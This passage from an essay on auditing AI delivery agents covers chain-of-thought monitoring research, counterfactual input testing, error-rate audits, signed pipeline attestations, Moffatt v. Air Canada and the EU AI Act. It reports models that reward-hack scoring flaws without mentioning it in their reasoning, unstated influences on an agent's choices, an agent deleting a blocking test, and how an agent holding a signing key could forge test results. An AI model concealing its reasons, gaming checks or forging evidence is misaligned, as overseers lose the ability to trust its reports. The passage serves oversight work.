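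The first two statements are true of reasoning the model writes before it acts, though not of an explanation someone requests later, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession". But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the model's choice also depends directly on everything else it has read, so a comment in a ticket can sway it without appearing in its reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. It gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

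In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings the flaw came up in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and they could have answered many of the questions without any written reasoning. A model that diagnoses a complicated fault may need to write out its steps to solve it, so the text may contain more of the reasoning that actually led to the answer. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) also found that monitors detected misbehaviour much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers.

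OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is harder to monitor. A company therefore can't assume that results about one model's reasoning apply to the next. It also may not have the full reasoning, because some suppliers provide only a summary.

An investigator can still use the agent's written reasoning as a lead. If the agent wrote that it would delete a test because the test blocked the release, she knows which file to check. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a comment in the ticket, she can't conclude that the comment didn't affect the decision.

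### Changing one input at a time

An engineer can test whether something the agent didn't mention influenced its decision by running the model with and without it. Suppose the agent released a version on a Friday evening, and its reasoning cited only the passing tests. The ticket also contained a salesperson's comment that a client needed the new version that night. The engineer runs the recorded conversation 20 times unchanged and 20 times with a neutral comment in place of the salesperson's. The agent releases the version in 18 of the first 20 runs and 6 of the second 20.

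The comment raised the release rate by 60 percentage points. With so few runs, the true effect could be anywhere from about 30 to 77 points, but the comment clearly had an effect, and the agent's reasoning didn't mention it.

This still doesn't prove that the comment caused Friday's release, because the agent released the version in 30% of the runs without it. If the comment never makes the agent less likely to release, the share of releases that depended on it is

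(0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 67%

The comment probably caused Friday's release, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the agent would have released the version without it.

The method can also miss a cause. If the agent read two comments urging a release, removing only one may not change its decision, even though removing both would. The method can also find false causes, since an engineer who tests 40 irrelevant inputs at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two to look influential by chance. She should start with a few plausible causes and repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

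The result is useful even if the cause on Friday remains uncertain. A salesperson's deadline isn't evidence that a version is safe, so the shop could remove such comments from the agent's input or require an approval that doesn't depend on them.

### Auditing an accepted error rate

Willis describes an older kind of audit in which a company showed that its controls prevented a forbidden event. A company that expects some errors must instead show that it accepted a certain error rate, measured the actual rate and kept it within that limit.

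To show that it accepted the risk, the company needs a dated decision by a named person who had the authority to accept it. The decision must predate the errors it covers and specify the kind of action, what counts as a failure and the highest tolerable failure rate. To show that it measured the rate, the company needs a complete count of actions and a reliable way to find failures. To show that it controlled the rate, it needs records of what the team did when the rate approached or passed the limit. Willis expects auditors to ask about the model's text inputs and outputs, the guardrails, the company's risk tolerance, and whether the company used evaluation software to calibrate that tolerance.

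An auditor should check the team's count of failures. Suppose the shop accepts a failure rate of up to 5% for routine library updates. In one quarter, the agent makes 1,200 updates and the team records 41 failures, or 3.4%. The auditor examines 100 of the other 1,159 updates at random and finds three failures that nobody recorded. At that rate there would be about 35 unrecorded failures, which brings the estimate to 76 failures, or 6.3%.

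A sample of 100 is too small to prove a breach, because the true rate could be from about 4% to 12%. But the auditor has learned that the team's figure is too low and that she needs a larger sample.

The older kind of proof is still the right one for events that a company won't accept, however rarely they occur. The company can show that the agent has no permission to delete the production database, and test that the database rejects the command. A company can therefore rule out errors in one kind of action and accept them in another, so Willis's rule in the Pop Goes the Stack interview, that a company unwilling to accept errors can't use language models, is too broad.

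An accepted failure rate covers only errors that occur when everybody has followed the process. A release that skipped its required tests was unjustified, even if it was the quarter's only failure.

### Signed evidence and separation of duties

DevOps Automated Governance, which Willis helped develop, produces audit evidence in the pipeline itself. In his 2025 talk, Willis traces it to a lunch conversation with Topo Pal about risk management in banks. Each step of the pipeline produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that records which check ran, on which package, and with what result. Before a release, a gate confirms that all the required attestations exist and have valid signatures.

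Only someone with the step's secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The statement also contains the package's fingerprint, so if anybody changes the package after the tests, the fingerprint no longer matches. This works only if the agent can't reach the secret keys. With the test program's key, an agent could sign a statement that tests had passed when they had never run.

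Signed statements can provide good evidence for the third test of justification, and they can record an approval for the first. They provide little evidence for the other two, because a validly signed test result may come from a test that misses the fault. They also help in measuring error rates. If every release needs a signed statement, the auditor can count releases from those statements instead of relying on the team's list.

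The evidence may also omit what people did. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery*, a practitioner's handbook, points out that a commit names a developer as its author but doesn't show how much of the agent's work that developer read.

Separation of duties is an older control that prevents one person from both making and approving a change. Fraud then requires two people to cooperate, and an honest mistake has to get past a second reader. Giving two agents different accounts formally satisfies this rule, but it may not provide an independent review.

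Suppose 3% of the changes one agent writes are faulty, and a second agent reviews them and misses 20% of the faults. If the two make their mistakes independently, 0.6% of changes will be faulty after review. But if both run the same model and read the same unclear ticket, they may misunderstand it in the same way. If the reviewer misses 70% of the faults for this reason, 2.1% of changes will be faulty after review. For risky changes, the team should use a reviewer that doesn't share the author's model and instructions, preferably a person with time to read the change.

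When an agent is audited by its error rate, the team that runs it can meet almost any limit if it also sets that limit and decides which changes count as failures. Someone outside the team should approve the limit and settle the doubtful cases.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can accept an error rate internally, but a customer harmed by one of the errors hasn't agreed to it. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

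After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the date of his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to another page of the site, which said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and was turned down.

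Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, remarking that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

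Air Canada had to pay only C$812.02, including interest and fees, in what Willis calls a big lawsuit. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The ruling was about negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information that somebody relied on. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and a company with records of careful testing might have had a better defence.

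The ruling's reasoning should apply if the online shop's agent publishes a wrong refund policy. It applies less directly if the agent deletes customers' data, where contracts and data protection law would matter more. The ruling also doesn't settle who inside the company should answer for the agent's decisions, so the shop should name an owner for each agent in advance. Nor does it settle whether the company can recover its loss from the agent's supplier, so the shop should check its contract with the supplier.

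### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains duties that resemble the controls in a delivery pipeline, and suppliers of governance software often cite them. The European Commission publishes the three most important articles, *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*. They apply only to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

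| Article | Main requirement for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works |
| 14, human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state |
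| 26, deployers | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the supplier and the authorities if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

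None of these articles requires a company to replay a session or to record a model's reasoning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper gives good advice about what to record, but its reading of the law is debatable. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring, and it expressly requires the names of the people involved only for certain biometric systems.

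The duties haven't started yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant new date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities.

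### Which delivery agents the Act covers

Most delivery agents probably fall outside these duties. Annex III is an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, and building and releasing software isn't one of them. The best guide to its limits is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines won't be binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects regulators to use them as a benchmark.

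Critical infrastructure looks like the closest match because it includes cloud services and data centres. But under the draft, an AI system in this area is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud provider's data centre would count, but one that manages trouble tickets or is used solely for cybersecurity would not. An agent that releases an online shop's payment service meets neither condition.

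Employment is the area where a delivery team could more easily end up with a high-risk system by accident. The European Commission treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that assigns bugs to whichever developer is available is not high-risk. If it assigns them according to each developer's past speed, or sends managers a weekly score for each developer, it probably is. A review agent that points out possible mistakes only to the developer who made them should not be high-risk, as long as its purpose isn't to press her to produce more.

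A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so human approval alone doesn't change it. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't change it either, since the Commission would assess them as a single system if they serve one high-risk purpose.

Under the draft, a general-purpose system may also count as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The shop should therefore check its supplier's terms, even if it uses the agent only for releases. If the shop turns an ordinary coding agent into a tool for ranking its developers, it may take on a provider's duties, which are heavier than a deployer's.

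If an agent writes code for an AI system in a medical device, that system may itself be high-risk. If it is, its provider has to meet the requirements even though an agent wrote the code.

A company outside the Act may still be audited. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery* expects auditors who use SOC 2, a common standard for companies that handle customers' data, to ask who requested an agent's change, what the agent accessed and who approved the result. For payment data, which falls under the card industry's PCI DSS standard, it recommends applying the same controls to agents as to human developers and logging everything agents do with the payment systems.
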